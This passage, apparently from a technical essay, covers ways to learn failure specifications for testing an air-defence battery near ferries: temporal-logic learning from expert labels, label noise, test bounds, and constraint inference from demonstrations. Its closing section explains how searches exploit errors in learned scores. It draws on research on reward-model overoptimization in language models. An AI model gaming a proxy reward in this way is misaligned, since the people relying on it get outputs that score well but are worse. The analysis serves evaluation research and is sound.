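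The program can use a hint to decide which rival formulas to compare first, or it can search only the formulas that fit the hint and widen the search if none agrees with the labels. Narrowing the search with correct hints of the first kind cut the number of labels by 10% for free traces and 16% in the environments. But when Roy and Huang let the program narrow the search with wrong hints, it identified the target in only 74 of 100 free runs and 43 of 80 environment runs. A wrong statement of the requirement itself reduced success to 58 of 100 free runs. Using the wrong hints only to order the rivals did not reduce success in this way.

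The officer's answer above could cause this problem in the harbour. Taken literally, it rules out every formula that makes an exception for an attacking drone. The remaining formulas would all reject a short trace in which the battery fires at an attacking drone above a ferry, so the program would never show that trace to the panel. People often leave out exceptions when they state a rule, so a navy should use hints only for ordering.

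### One question about the ferry

Suppose the labels so far leave two rules for the harbour battery:

- **The flat ban:** never fire above a ferry.
- **The ban with an exception:** never fire above a ferry unless the drone is attacking.

The rules give the same label to every engagement in which the battery never fires above a ferry. They also label an engagement a failure if the battery fires above a ferry at a drone that isn't attacking. To separate the rules, the program needs a trace in which the battery fires above a ferry, but only when the drone is attacking. The shortest such trace is a single moment in which the battery fires above a ferry while the drone is attacking.

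The program deletes the ban with an exception if the panel calls this a failure, and the flat ban if the panel accepts it. But this is the ferry case, on which the invented panel of five officers split three to two, and another panel drawn from the same navy could easily have voted the other way. The method tends to select such cases because it looks for traces that plausible rules classify differently, and these tend to be the traces on which experts disagree.

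The trace is also too short for the panel to judge. It doesn't show how high the drone was, how many passengers were on deck or whether the battery could have waited. The team would have to turn it into a full simulated engagement, and its choice of engagement could determine the answer. Most officers might accept the shot if the drone was two seconds from the base but reject it if the drone was eight seconds away. The three conditions are the same in both engagements, so if the panel accepts one and rejects the other, no formula built from those conditions can match both labels. The program would end up with an empty list. The team would then at least know that it needs another condition, such as "a safer shot is available".

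The method may be more useful for drafting rules than for deciding between them. It reduces a large number of possible rules to two that a lawyer can read, with an example of how they differ. The official responsible for the weapon could then choose one and sign it, so the choice would not depend on which five officers happened to be on duty.

### When some labels are wrong

On average, Roy and Huang's program needed about 16 labels for free traces, counting the starting sample. Suppose each label from a human panel has a 90% chance of matching the verdict a proper review would reach, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 16 are right is then 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. A single wrong label eliminates the true rule, because the program deletes any formula that disagrees with a label and never restores it. For a 90% chance that all 16 are right, each label would need a 99.3% chance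 of being right.

Extra votes help correct careless mistakes. If five officers label each trace, each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and the chance that all 16 majority labels are right rises to 87%. Extra votes help much less with the contested trace, where the officers are nearly evenly split. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work.

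Other methods allow for some wrong labels by looking for the shortest formula that misclassifies at most a set share of the traces. This tolerance is meant to absorb clerical errors. With 16 traces and a tolerance of 10%, the formula may misclassify one. If only the contested trace separates the flat ban from the ban with an exception, both are within the tolerance whatever the panel answered. The program would then return the flat ban because it is shorter, even if the panel had decided the legal question in favour of the exception.

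*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with errors in the traces themselves, such as a faulty sensor reading. The method groups each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it in at most *k* yes-or-no values. A trace with two conditions and two moments has four such values, so with *k* = 1 its group has five members, including the original. A trace counts as correctly classified only if the formula agrees with its label on at least one member of its group. In their tests, the formulas this method learned from uncertain traces were closer to the true formulas than those learned by existing methods.

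This tolerance makes sense for recordings from live trials, but in the harbour case it could prevent the panel's answer from separating the two rules. With *k* = 1, the program can treat any one value in the contested trace as wrong. If the panel called the trace a failure, the ban with an exception would still fit, because the program could assume that the drone wasn't attacking. The flat ban would likewise survive a verdict of acceptable if the program assumed that there was no ferry. The simulator records exactly where the ferry was, so the team should reserve this tolerance for values that are uncertain.

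When people disagree because they have different standards, learning several formulas may be better than learning one. Linard, Torre and colleagues (2022), in *Inference of Multi-Class STL Specifications for Multi-Label Human-Robot Encounters*, asked people to steer around an approaching robot in a simulation, with instructions to hurry, to put safety first or to walk normally. One person's safe path looked like another's normal one, so they let a path carry more than one label and learned a formula for each label. A navy could learn one formula from its stricter officers and another from the rest, and refer any engagement that the two formulas classify differently to the responsible official.

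### What 300 tests guarantee

Once the program has settled on a formula, Roy and Huang check it on *P* fresh traces drawn at random from a chosen source. If the formula is wrong on a share *ε* of the traces from that source, the chance that it agrees with the teacher on all *P* of them is (1 − *ε*)^*P*, which is at most e^(−*εP*). Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* gives the bound

*ε* = ln(1/*δ*) / *P*.

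With 300 tests and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 3.0 / 300, or 1%. A formula that is wrong on more than 1% of traces therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests.

This bound is less reassuring when failures are rare. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 ordinary harbour engagements is a failure, and that the learned formula is "nothing is ever a failure". The formula passes 300 random tests if none of them contains a failure, which has a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The bound is still correct, because the formula is wrong on only 0.1% of engagements, but those are all of the failures. To have a 95% chance of catching this formula, the panel would have to review about 3,000 engagements, which would take 100 days at 30 a day.

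Random tests also missed most of the wrong formulas in the environments in Roy and Huang's experiments. The quicker version of the program ended with a wrong formula 135 times there. Sixty random tests exposed 3 of these, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas they missed were wrong on at most 0.2% of random runs, because random actions rarely led to the situations where those formulas differed from the target. For free traces, where the tests could contain any sequence of events, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas.

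A team could draw more of its tests from dangerous engagements. This would quickly expose a formula that never labels anything a failure, but the error bound would then apply to that mixture. The bound covers only the distribution the tests came from, and a search is meant to find engagements outside the ordinary ones. A formula that is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary engagements may be wrong on half of those a search finds.

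Wang and colleagues try to keep a guarantee when the traces change. At a target of 95%, the label or labels given to a new engagement should include the right one at least 95% of the time. They set aside some labelled traces, measure how far the formula's robustness is from agreeing with each label, and calculate a margin from these distances. If the margin were 12 metres in the harbour, an engagement with a robustness between −12 and 12 would get both labels, "failure" and "acceptable", and the team could send it to the panel.

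The guarantee normally requires the new traces to resemble the ones set aside. When they don't, Wang and colleagues give more weight to the old traces that look most like the new ones. They also adjust the formula using a small labelled sample from the new conditions. In their tests, formulas fitted only to the original data did worse under the new conditions, and the adjustment recovered much of the loss. Reweighting the margin made little further difference.

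The method assumes that people would still label any given trace in the same way, and that the old traces cover the new conditions at least thinly. A search strains the second assumption. Wang and colleagues measure how much information survives the reweighting with

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose the harbour team sets aside 300 engagements, but only ten resemble those the search is finding. If those ten have a weight of 20 each and the rest have 0.1 each, the effective sample size is about 13. If the search moves to engagements unlike any of the 300, there are no relevant ones to reweight.

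The remaining option is to collect new labels for engagements that the search finds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that recorded or hand-made examples of bad behaviour can hardly cover all the ways of going wrong. They train a controller to satisfy the current formula, add its runs to the data as bad examples, learn a new formula and repeat. They can label those runs automatically because they aim to copy an expert, so anything the controller does counts as different from the expert's behaviour. A navy can't label engagements this way, since many of those that a search finds will be acceptable. Its panel would have to label a sample after each round.

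### Weights learned from preferences

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, write the temporal-logic formula by hand. They learn only how much each part of it matters, using people's comparisons between pairs of drives.

Each part of the formula gets a positive weight that multiplies its score. For two parts joined by "and",

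weighted robustness = the smaller of (*w*₁ × score 1) and (*w*₂ × score 2).

A program looks for weights that give the preferred drive the higher robustness in each pair. The weights are positive, so they can't change the sign of the robustness and turn a violation into a pass. The researchers chose this design because passengers sometimes prefer a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal. They tested the method with eight people and two driving scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. It matched people's preferences about as well as existing methods, which usually chose unsafe drives when those were available.

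For the harbour, suppose an acceptable engagement must satisfy minimum distances between wreckage and vessels and minimum times before the drone would reach the base. Two engagements satisfy both requirements:

| Engagement | Spare distance | Spare time | Unweighted robustness | Robustness with weights 0.1 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 m | 6 s | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 m | 12 s | 10 | 1 |

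Without weights, B looks safer only because the calculation treats one second as equal to one metre. If the officers prefer A, weights of 0.1 for distance and 1 for time reproduce their preference. The weights put metres and seconds on a common scale, which corrects the problem that made the earlier search concentrate on interceptor misses. They also help the search find the engagements that officers consider worse among those that violate the formula.

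The weights can't change which engagements count as failures, because the handwritten formula determines that. If the formula bans all firing above ferries, no number of comparisons will produce an exception for an attacking drone. The method is therefore safe to add to the written prohibitions but poorly suited to learning what counts as excessive harm.

### What "hostile" stands for

A rule such as "the battery never fires at a drone that isn't hostile" is easy to read, but deciding whether a drone is hostile may require most of the judgment. Checking the rule requires classifying each drone as hostile or not at every moment of the simulation. That classification could come from at least three sources, and the rule's meaning depends on which one is used.

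If the battery's own software decides whether a drone is hostile, the rule is nearly worthless as a test. A battery that mistakes a television crew's drone for an armed one and shoots it down has, by its own assessment, fired at a hostile drone, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the simulator decides from the drone's true status, the rule catches this mistake. But it also fails the battery when the crew's drone was flying an attack profile and ignoring radio calls, even though any reasonable commander would have excused the shot. Neither version tests what the attacker could have known, which is the legal standard.

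The third candidate is a separate model trained on experts' judgments of hostility. This may come closest to the legal question, but it puts a classifier inside the formula. An officer can read "never fires at a drone that isn't hostile" without knowing why the model gave one drone a hostility score of 0.48 and another 0.52. The robustness of the condition would be the score minus a threshold, so a search that tried to lower the robustness would look for weaknesses in the hostility model as well as in the battery. The same problem affects "attacking" in the ferry rules, and it affects "a safer shot is available" even more.

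Temporal operators can also magnify a model's mistakes. Suppose a rule requires the battery never to aim at a civilian vessel, and a model checks this once a second. A single false alarm is then enough to mark the whole engagement as a violation. If the model raises a false alarm in 1% of seconds, independently, a 60-second engagement in which the battery did nothing wrong has a 45% chance of being wrongly marked as one. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower this figure, but a model that is 99% accurate from second to second can still be much less accurate over whole engagements.

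A team can reduce these problems by defining each condition and naming the program or person that decides whether it holds. The panel can judge contested conditions as separate questions, such as whether the drone was attacking at the moment of launch. If a learned model decides a condition, the team should test that model as thoroughly as it would a failure classifier.

It is better to define a term by measurements where they capture its meaning well enough. For example, "attacking" might mean "within 3 kilometres of the base and closing at more than 30 metres per second", which gives lawyers a specific definition to debate. But this definition would exclude a drone carrying a bomb towards the base at 25 metres per second.

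## Inferring constraints from demonstrations of acceptable engagements

In every method so far, officers judge what the battery did. With constraint inference, they could instead do the battery's job in the simulator, deciding when to fire, while a program records their choices and infers what they refuse to do. This may suit rules that people follow more reliably than they can state. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) report a human study in which inferring rules from how people arranged objects had benefits over asking them to state the rules.

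Suppose an officer could have shot down the drone at once but waited eight seconds, which let it get closer to the base. If the officer's aim was to stop it as early as possible, something must have ruled out the earlier shot. One engagement isn't enough to identify the reason. After a few dozen, the program may find that officers wait when a ferry is underneath and fire at once over empty water.

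### Cheaper paths that the expert did not take

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for vehicles that have to avoid obstacles. The algorithm is given how the vehicle moves, where it starts and finishes, and what the demonstrator wants to minimize, such as path length, but not where the obstacles are.

1. The program divides the space into cells and marks every cell that a demonstration passes through as safe.
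2. It generates other paths that the vehicle could have taken to the same goal at a lower cost. It does this by repeatedly changing a path in a random direction, by a random amount that keeps the path feasible and cheaper than the demonstration.
3. It assumes that each cheaper path passes through at least one unsafe cell, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.
4. A solver looks for a way of marking the remaining cells safe or unsafe that fits all of these facts.
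5. To find the cells that must be unsafe, the program supposes that each one in turn is safe. If the solver then finds no consistent answer, that cell is unsafe.

A path that scores better than the demonstration but differs from it along its whole length gives little information, because any of its new cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore vary a short stretch at a time. For the harbour, the program would change only the launch time, moving it one second earlier, then two, and so on up to eight. Each earlier launch would have stopped the drone sooner, so the program would mark all eight as unsafe.

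In one test, the obstacle was a U-shape on a 25-cell grid, which allows about 34 million possible obstacles. Four demonstrated paths narrowed these to 256 when the program used only the fact that the paths were safe. Adding the paths that scored better than the demonstrations narrowed them to three. No further demonstration could have separated those three, because no better-scoring path went through just one of the two doubtful cells.

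Even with unlimited demonstrations, the method can prove an obstacle unsafe only near its surface, no deeper than the vehicle can move in one time step. Demonstrations in the harbour could therefore show how close to a ferry officers will let wreckage fall, but not how much worse it is to hit a crowded deck than an empty one, because officers would avoid both.

The program also needs suitable measurements. When Chou and colleagues gave it the steepness of the ground, it recovered a robot's exact slope limit from a single demonstration. A harbour program that had only map coordinates might learn to avoid the ferry's usual route but not a ferry that had left that route.

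Later methods need less prior knowledge. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns a model of the system's motion from the demonstrations and uses it to generate the more rewarding alternatives. This avoids trying out unsafe behaviour on a real robot. A navy with a good simulator needs this less, since a simulated launch endangers nobody. The navy would still need to know what the officers were trying to achieve, which the main version of the method also assumes is known.

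### Formulas learned from successes alone

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) infers temporal-logic formulas. The formulas combine three kinds of requirement: a condition always holds, an event eventually happens, or one event happens before another. A map of unsafe cells can't easily express the third kind. A person supplies the candidate conditions and events. The program starts with a probability for each formula and updates it after seeing the demonstrations.

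A formula that accepts everything would fit any set of successes, so the update favours strict formulas. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula with *n* requirements multiplies its weight by 2^*n*, so an extra requirement that every demonstration happens to meet doubles the formula's odds each time. After ten demonstrations, "no ferry is underneath at launch" has gained a factor of 1,024, and so has "the wind is westerly" if wind direction is on the list and the wind was westerly in all ten.

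*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a program learned rules from 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. With one choice of starting probabilities, the program learned that the fork must go down before the spoon. Nobody had required this order, but people had followed it in 67 of the demonstrations.

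Cuellar and colleagues screen out such coincidences by keeping a pattern only if the estimated probability that all the demonstrations would satisfy it by chance is below 5%. In the harbour, the program could compare the officers' launches with launches at random times. If the wind was westerly in 80% of the random launches, ten westerly launches in a row would have an 11% probability, and the program would drop the pattern. If there was no ferry underneath in 40% of the random launches, ten such launches in a row would have a probability of about 0.01%, and the program would keep the pattern.

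The 2021 paper also contains the closest military precedent for learning a failure specification for weapons from labels. The researchers, some of them from Lockheed Martin, simulated 24 air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander labelled whether each exercise had achieved three objectives, but these labels recorded military success and did not address lawfulness.

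The program learned from both successes and failures. On exercises held back from training, its F1 scores were 0.674 for air superiority, 0.712 for destroying the target and 0.877 for limiting friendly losses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines false alarms with missed cases. Neural networks scored between 0.481 and 0.533 and tended to predict the more common outcome. The exact figures mean little with only 24 exercises and one expert.

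The formulas are more informative. The one for limiting friendly losses also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither is necessary for keeping losses low, but both often happened when losses were low. If a navy used this formula to specify failure, an aircraft that rightly held its fire and came home undamaged would count as a failure.

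### An officer who waits

All of these methods interpret an officer's actions by assuming something about the reasons for them. An officer who waits eight seconds before launching, with no ferry nearby, may be cautious, may be following an order, or may not have noticed the drone at first, and the battery's launch time is the same in all three cases.

A cautious officer might wait for a clearer camera picture before destroying a drone. If the program's cost counts only the seconds until the drone is destroyed, it will infer that acting sooner was prohibited, when the officer only preferred to wait. Chou and colleagues allow for some inefficiency. When they recorded people steering in a driving simulator, they treated any path with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that the path was unsafe fell from one to zero. If the officer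 destroyed the drone after 30 seconds, an alternative that took 28 seconds would be unsafe with a probability of 67%. One that took 22 seconds would count as certainly unsafe, so the allowance is too small if the officer spent eight seconds waiting for a clearer picture.

Demonstrations from several officers can help distinguish caution from a shared rule. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one above) tested this in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, using a small grid and two simulated experts. One expert preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could cross water. Given ten paths from each expert, but not which expert had made which path, the program learned their preferences and correctly marked the water as off limits. It also marked some ordinary ground that neither expert had happened to visit, and in the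 harbour such errors would be false alarms.

The program treated a place as a possible constraint only if no expert had entered it. If a navy copied this method, one officer who fired over a ferry would remove that act from the possible constraints, so the navy would end up with the standard of its most permissive officer.

Suppose the officer is under orders to hold fire until a friendly helicopter has landed. The officer is competent and is obeying a constraint, but that constraint has nothing to do with what makes an engagement a failure. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes demonstrators who perform well under a restriction, such as an awkward joystick, from those who are inconsistent. Orders are fairly easy to handle if the team records them. The team can add the order to the known constraints, so that firing before the landing no longer counts as an option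 the officer declined.

The assumption that the officer knew about the more efficient option fails when the officer misses a cue. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) lists inattention and control delays among the reasons people give faulty demonstrations. If an officer overlooks the drone and waits, the result is a false prohibition. Overlooking the ferry and firing is more serious, because the method of Chou and colleagues marks everything in a demonstration as safe, so one lapse could cause a real failure to be missed. The Bayesian method is more robust to such lapses, since its settings let four demonstrations that satisfy a formula offset one that violates it.

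How good the demonstrator must be also depends on what the program is learning. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson show that the program can learn where a condition holds, such as how close counts as "near the ferry", even if the officer's overall plan is merely permissible. To learn how the conditions fit together, the program needs an officer whose choice of plan is also somewhat efficient.

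Proportionality would be hard to learn even from an officer who made no mistakes. Chou and colleagues look for a constraint that stays the same across tasks, but an officer who would not fire at a surveillance drone over a ferry might fire at one carrying a large bomb. The program would have to treat the military advantage as part of the situation, and the officers would have to demonstrate enough combinations of advantage and danger to show how their limit on danger changes with the advantage.

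### States from which failure is inevitable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the program recovers a larger set than the failures the officers are avoiding, even when the officers make no mistakes and the program has an exact description of what they want.

Their example is a person driving through a forest. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. A car that is two metres from a tree and moving fast hasn't hit it yet, but steering or braking can no longer prevent the crash. The backward reachable tube contains all such states as well as the crashes. More exactly, a state is in the tube if no control policy can guarantee avoiding failure when disturbances such as wind are as unfavourable as possible.

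The first of the argument's two parts shows that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the tube. Entering the tube leads to a crash, and the tube includes every crash, so a driver avoids crashing exactly when they stay out of the tube. The best way to drive is therefore the same whether the rule is "don't hit trees" or "don't enter the tube".

The second part shows which of the two a common learning method recovers. The program trains a simulated driver to earn as much reward as possible, and then trains a classifier to tell the states this driver visits from those the experts visit. In the first round, the simulated driver has no constraint and behaves with some randomness, so it visits every state occasionally. The ideal classifier gives each state the score

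log(how often the simulated driver visits it / how often the experts visit it).

The experts never enter the tube, so the denominator there is zero and the score is infinite. If they visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the score is finite everywhere else, so the states with an infinite score are exactly those in the tube. This proof assumes a perfect learner and very broad demonstrations, though combining many tasks makes this coverage easier to achieve.

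Qadri and colleagues then tested the result under imperfect learning. They simulated two cars that had to get around a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the other by only 0.7. The team trained programs that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations from them, and learned a constraint for each car. Separately, they calculated each car's true tube with a standard numerical solver.

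The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's constraint was larger than the agile car's. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the limited range of starting points and destinations. The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier work on agile systems seemed to show that the method recovers the failure set.

The tube may even be the better thing to learn for testing the same weapon. A panel may call a launch reckless because the battery could no longer guarantee the passengers' safety, even if the ferry happened to turn away. Problems arise when a navy applies the learned rule to a different weapon.

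### Two interceptors and one ferry

Suppose wreckage will fall on a patch of water 100 metres across, and the engagement fails if a ferry is in the patch when it lands. The ferry moves at 10 metres per second and may turn. One battery fires an interceptor that flies for 20 seconds and that the crew cannot recall. The ferry could cover 200 metres in that time, so the experts never launch when it is within 200 metres of the patch. Another battery's interceptor also flies for 20 seconds, but the crew can call it off until 5 seconds before impact. At that point they need a margin of only 50 metres.

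| Ferry's distance from the patch at the last chance to stop the shot | Battery without recall | Battery with recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 metres | too close | too close |
| 150 metres | too close | acceptable |
| 250 metres | acceptable | acceptable |

Both groups of experts avoid the same failure, but the program learns a 200-metre rule from one group and a 50-metre rule from the other because the last chance to prevent it comes at a different time for each group.

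If the navy applies the 200-metre rule to the battery with recall, it will wrongly count as a failure every shot that continues with a ferry between 50 and 200 metres away. If an engineer then adjusted the software to satisfy the rule, it would abandon good shots and endanger the base. Qadri and colleagues likewise conclude that a constraint learned on a sluggish car makes an agile one too cautious.

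Applying the 50-metre rule to the battery without recall has the opposite effect, a missed failure. The battery launches when a ferry is 150 metres from the patch and heading towards it. The rule passes the launch, but when the wreckage comes down 20 seconds later, the ferry is 50 metres inside the patch, at its centre.

The program misses the failure because it checks the rule only at the last chance to stop the shot. If it checked throughout the flight, it would detect the ferry breaking the 50-metre rule just after ten seconds. This agrees with the analysis by Qadri and colleagues, who find no harm in transferring a constraint from a very agile system to a less agile one when the program plans over the whole run. But checking the whole flight brings back the problem of judging by outcomes. If the ferry turns away after eight seconds, it never comes within 50 metres, so the program passes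 a launch that the panel might call reckless.

The crew's reaction time also affects the margin. Suppose officers on the battery with recall take three seconds to react to a turning ferry. They have to decide eight seconds before impact, so they keep 80 metres. Software that reacts almost instantly needs only 50 metres, and the learned rule would wrongly count its shots with margins between 50 and 80 metres as failures. A software update that shortens the battery's reaction time could make the rule out of date in the same way.

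Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on several systems and keeping only the states that the experts avoid on all of them, but they haven't tested this. With these two batteries, it would give the 50-metre rule, which still forbids more states than the failure set contains and would still miss reckless launches by the battery without recall.

Their other suggestion, to learn from measurements that don't depend on the system's motion, works better here. If the program compares the time the ferry would need to reach the patch with the time left to impact, both groups demonstrate the same rule, that at the last chance to stop the shot, the ferry must need at least as long to reach the patch as the wreckage does. For an interceptor that the crew can recall until 12 seconds before impact, the rule gives a margin of 120 metres, although nobody has given demonstrations with that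 weapon. However, the team itself has to think of this measurement, and harder cases may have no measurement this convenient.

There is some theoretical support for using both batteries. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier proofs that demonstrations on as few as two sufficiently different systems can reveal an expert's reward well enough to transfer it. Their program chooses the system on which the expert should demonstrate next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. These results concern rewards rather than constraints, but the idea of varying the system to save demonstrations carries over, since changing the recall time in a simulator is much easier than finding another hour of an officer's time.

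### What a demonstration adds to a label

In the grid test by Chou and colleagues, labelling the four paths acceptable would have ruled out far fewer obstacles than knowing that the expert had chosen them over paths that better met the expert's objective. A demonstration is therefore like an "acceptable" label plus a set of inferred "unacceptable" labels, which are only as reliable as the assumptions about the officer.

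The officer's choice provides that extra information only if there was a tempting alternative. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that demonstrations collected without the constraint in mind may not reduce uncertainty about it. Recordings of routine training, in which officers mostly fire over empty water, would teach a program little about ferries. The team should set up engagements in which the quickest shot is questionable.

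Labels can cover engagements that officers would never produce. For example, a search may find a trace in which the battery fires at a drone that has already crashed, and an officer can judge it. Labels are also more practical than demonstrations for massed attacks. Officers could demonstrate those engagements only by slowing the simulation down, which gives them more time to think than any crew would have.

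Demonstrations and expert judgments work best together when the program checks its inferences with the officer. If the officer waited eight seconds, the program can replay the engagement with an immediate launch and have the officer judge whether that would have been a failure. If the officer says yes, the inferred label becomes an expert judgment. If the officer was waiting for a clearer picture, was under orders or hadn't seen the drone, the program discards the inference. The same question is useful wherever the demonstrations leave a gap, such as in places no officer has visited, or when a ferry is 150 metres away and the weapon has changed.

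## How a search exploits a learned failure score

A learned *E* will disagree with the panel about some engagements, whether the team learns it from labels or from demonstrations. In randomly chosen harbour traffic, the team can measure how often this happens and allow for it. The errors matter more in a search, because the search looks for high scores and an error can produce a high score as easily as a real failure can.

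The argument has three premises:

1. The learned score of a trace is the panel's judgment of how bad the engagement was, plus an error.
2. The search keeps the traces with the highest scores.
3. A trace can score high because the engagement was bad, because the error was large, or both.

The search keeps traces with high scores, so these traces will tend to have larger errors than ordinary traces, even if the errors average zero over all engagements. The same applies when the search uses a temporal-logic formula and keeps traces with low robustness.

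### Half of a high score

How much damage this does depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that the panel's judgment (the true part of the score) and the error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is on a scale without limits, such as the log-odds that a classifier computes before converting them to a number between 0 and 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this case. When both means are zero, it reduces to

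expected true part = score × variance of true part / (variance of true part + variance of error).

If the true part and the error have equal variances, a trace that scores 4 has an expected true part of 2 and an expected error of 2. A more accurate classifier, with an error variance of 0.25, would raise the expected true part to 3.2.

This is disappointing but not dangerous. A trace that scores 6 is still worse on average than one that scores 4, so more searching always helps, even though the traces it finds are less bad than their scores indicate.

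### A few very large errors

Now suppose that one trace in 1,000 contains something that was not in the classifier's training data, such as a ferry that appears twice on the radar. The standard deviation of the error is 10 on those traces instead of 1. Everything else stays the same.

| Score | Expected true part, ordinary errors only | Expected true part, with the rare large errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
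| 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.1 |

With ordinary errors alone, about one in 130 million random traces would score above 8. Large errors raise that to about one in 4,700, so nearly every trace that scores above 8 does so because of a large error, and on average these traces are hardly worse than a routine engagement. A random search would need about 370 traces to find a score above 4. Searching a dozen times longer would turn up a score above 8, replacing a useful top result with a worthless one.

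Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more extreme version. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true part and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true part, then as the search selects for higher scores, the expected true part falls back to that of a randomly picked trace. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the true part has no upper limit, the expected true part rises without limit.

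They also tested which case applies to reward models, which language model developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The scores from the two models they examined looked mostly light-tailed over tens of thousands of texts, although one plot was ambiguous. This suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true part of the score. A navy could plot its classifier's scores on random engagements in the same way, but random engagements seldom reach the extreme scores that a search does, so a light-tailed plot would be weak evidence that the errors are light-tailed.

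Converting the score to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't help a search that keeps the highest-scoring traces, because the conversion leaves their order unchanged.

### What happened to reward models

Developers optimise language models to score highly on a reward model, and have long known that too much optimisation makes the answers worse. Measuring the effect takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

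One of their two methods, best-of-*N*, generates *N* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing, which is overoptimization. They measured the amount of optimisation by the divergence *K*, which says how far the selected answers depart from what the model would have produced unguided. For best-of-*N*,

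*K* = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a *K* of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. With *d* = √*K*, the gold score followed the curve *d*(*α* − *βd*), which peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The researchers chose this curve using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *N* = 60,000.

The formula for normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, since it implies that the gold score always rises with the proxy's. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better in training, the proxy goes on rewarding length past the point where it helps. Similarly, if engagements with more vessels nearby were usually worse in training, a harbour classifier could give a higher failure score for any added vessel, and the search would fill the harbour with empty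 barges.

The pattern also occurs outside text. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that optimising an imperfect reward first helped and then hurt in a wide range of simulated environments.

### How much searching the labels support

Larger proxies and more labels both reduced overoptimization in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. They prove that

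true gain ≤ *σ*√(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The true gain is how much higher the selected answer's gold score is, on average, than an unselected answer's. *σ* is the standard deviation of the gold scores, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *K* is now the most divergence the optimiser may use. *p* is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for the question at hand, which roughly measures how much labels from one case help with another.

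The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. When scores are normal, no selection with divergence *K* can raise their average by more than *σ*√(2*K*), however good the labels are. The second term comes from the limited number of comparisons. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are candidates for this question, and in the model the labels contain no information about any other answer. Even with perfect use of the labels, a search can only find the best of those 2*pM* candidates, whose expected gain is at most *σ*√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

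Once *K* passes ln(1 + 2*pM*), more optimisation can't raise the ceiling. Suppose a panel has compared 2,000 pairs of engagements.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ln(1 + 2*pM*) | 8.29 | 3.71 |
| *N* at which best-of-*N* uses that much divergence | about 11,000 | about 110 |
| Ceiling on the true gain | 4.1*σ* | 2.7*σ* |

The labels support picking the best of at most about 11,000 candidates if every label is relevant to the current search. That limit falls to about 110 if only one label in a hundred is relevant, perhaps because few of the labelled engagements involved ferries. With *p* = 1, going from 2,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only a quarter.

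Even these figures are optimistic. To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a method that uses ln(*p*√(2*M*)) in place of ln(1 + 2*pM*). With 2,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, that corresponds to the best of about 170. With *p* = 0.01, their guarantee applies only once the panel has made 80,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

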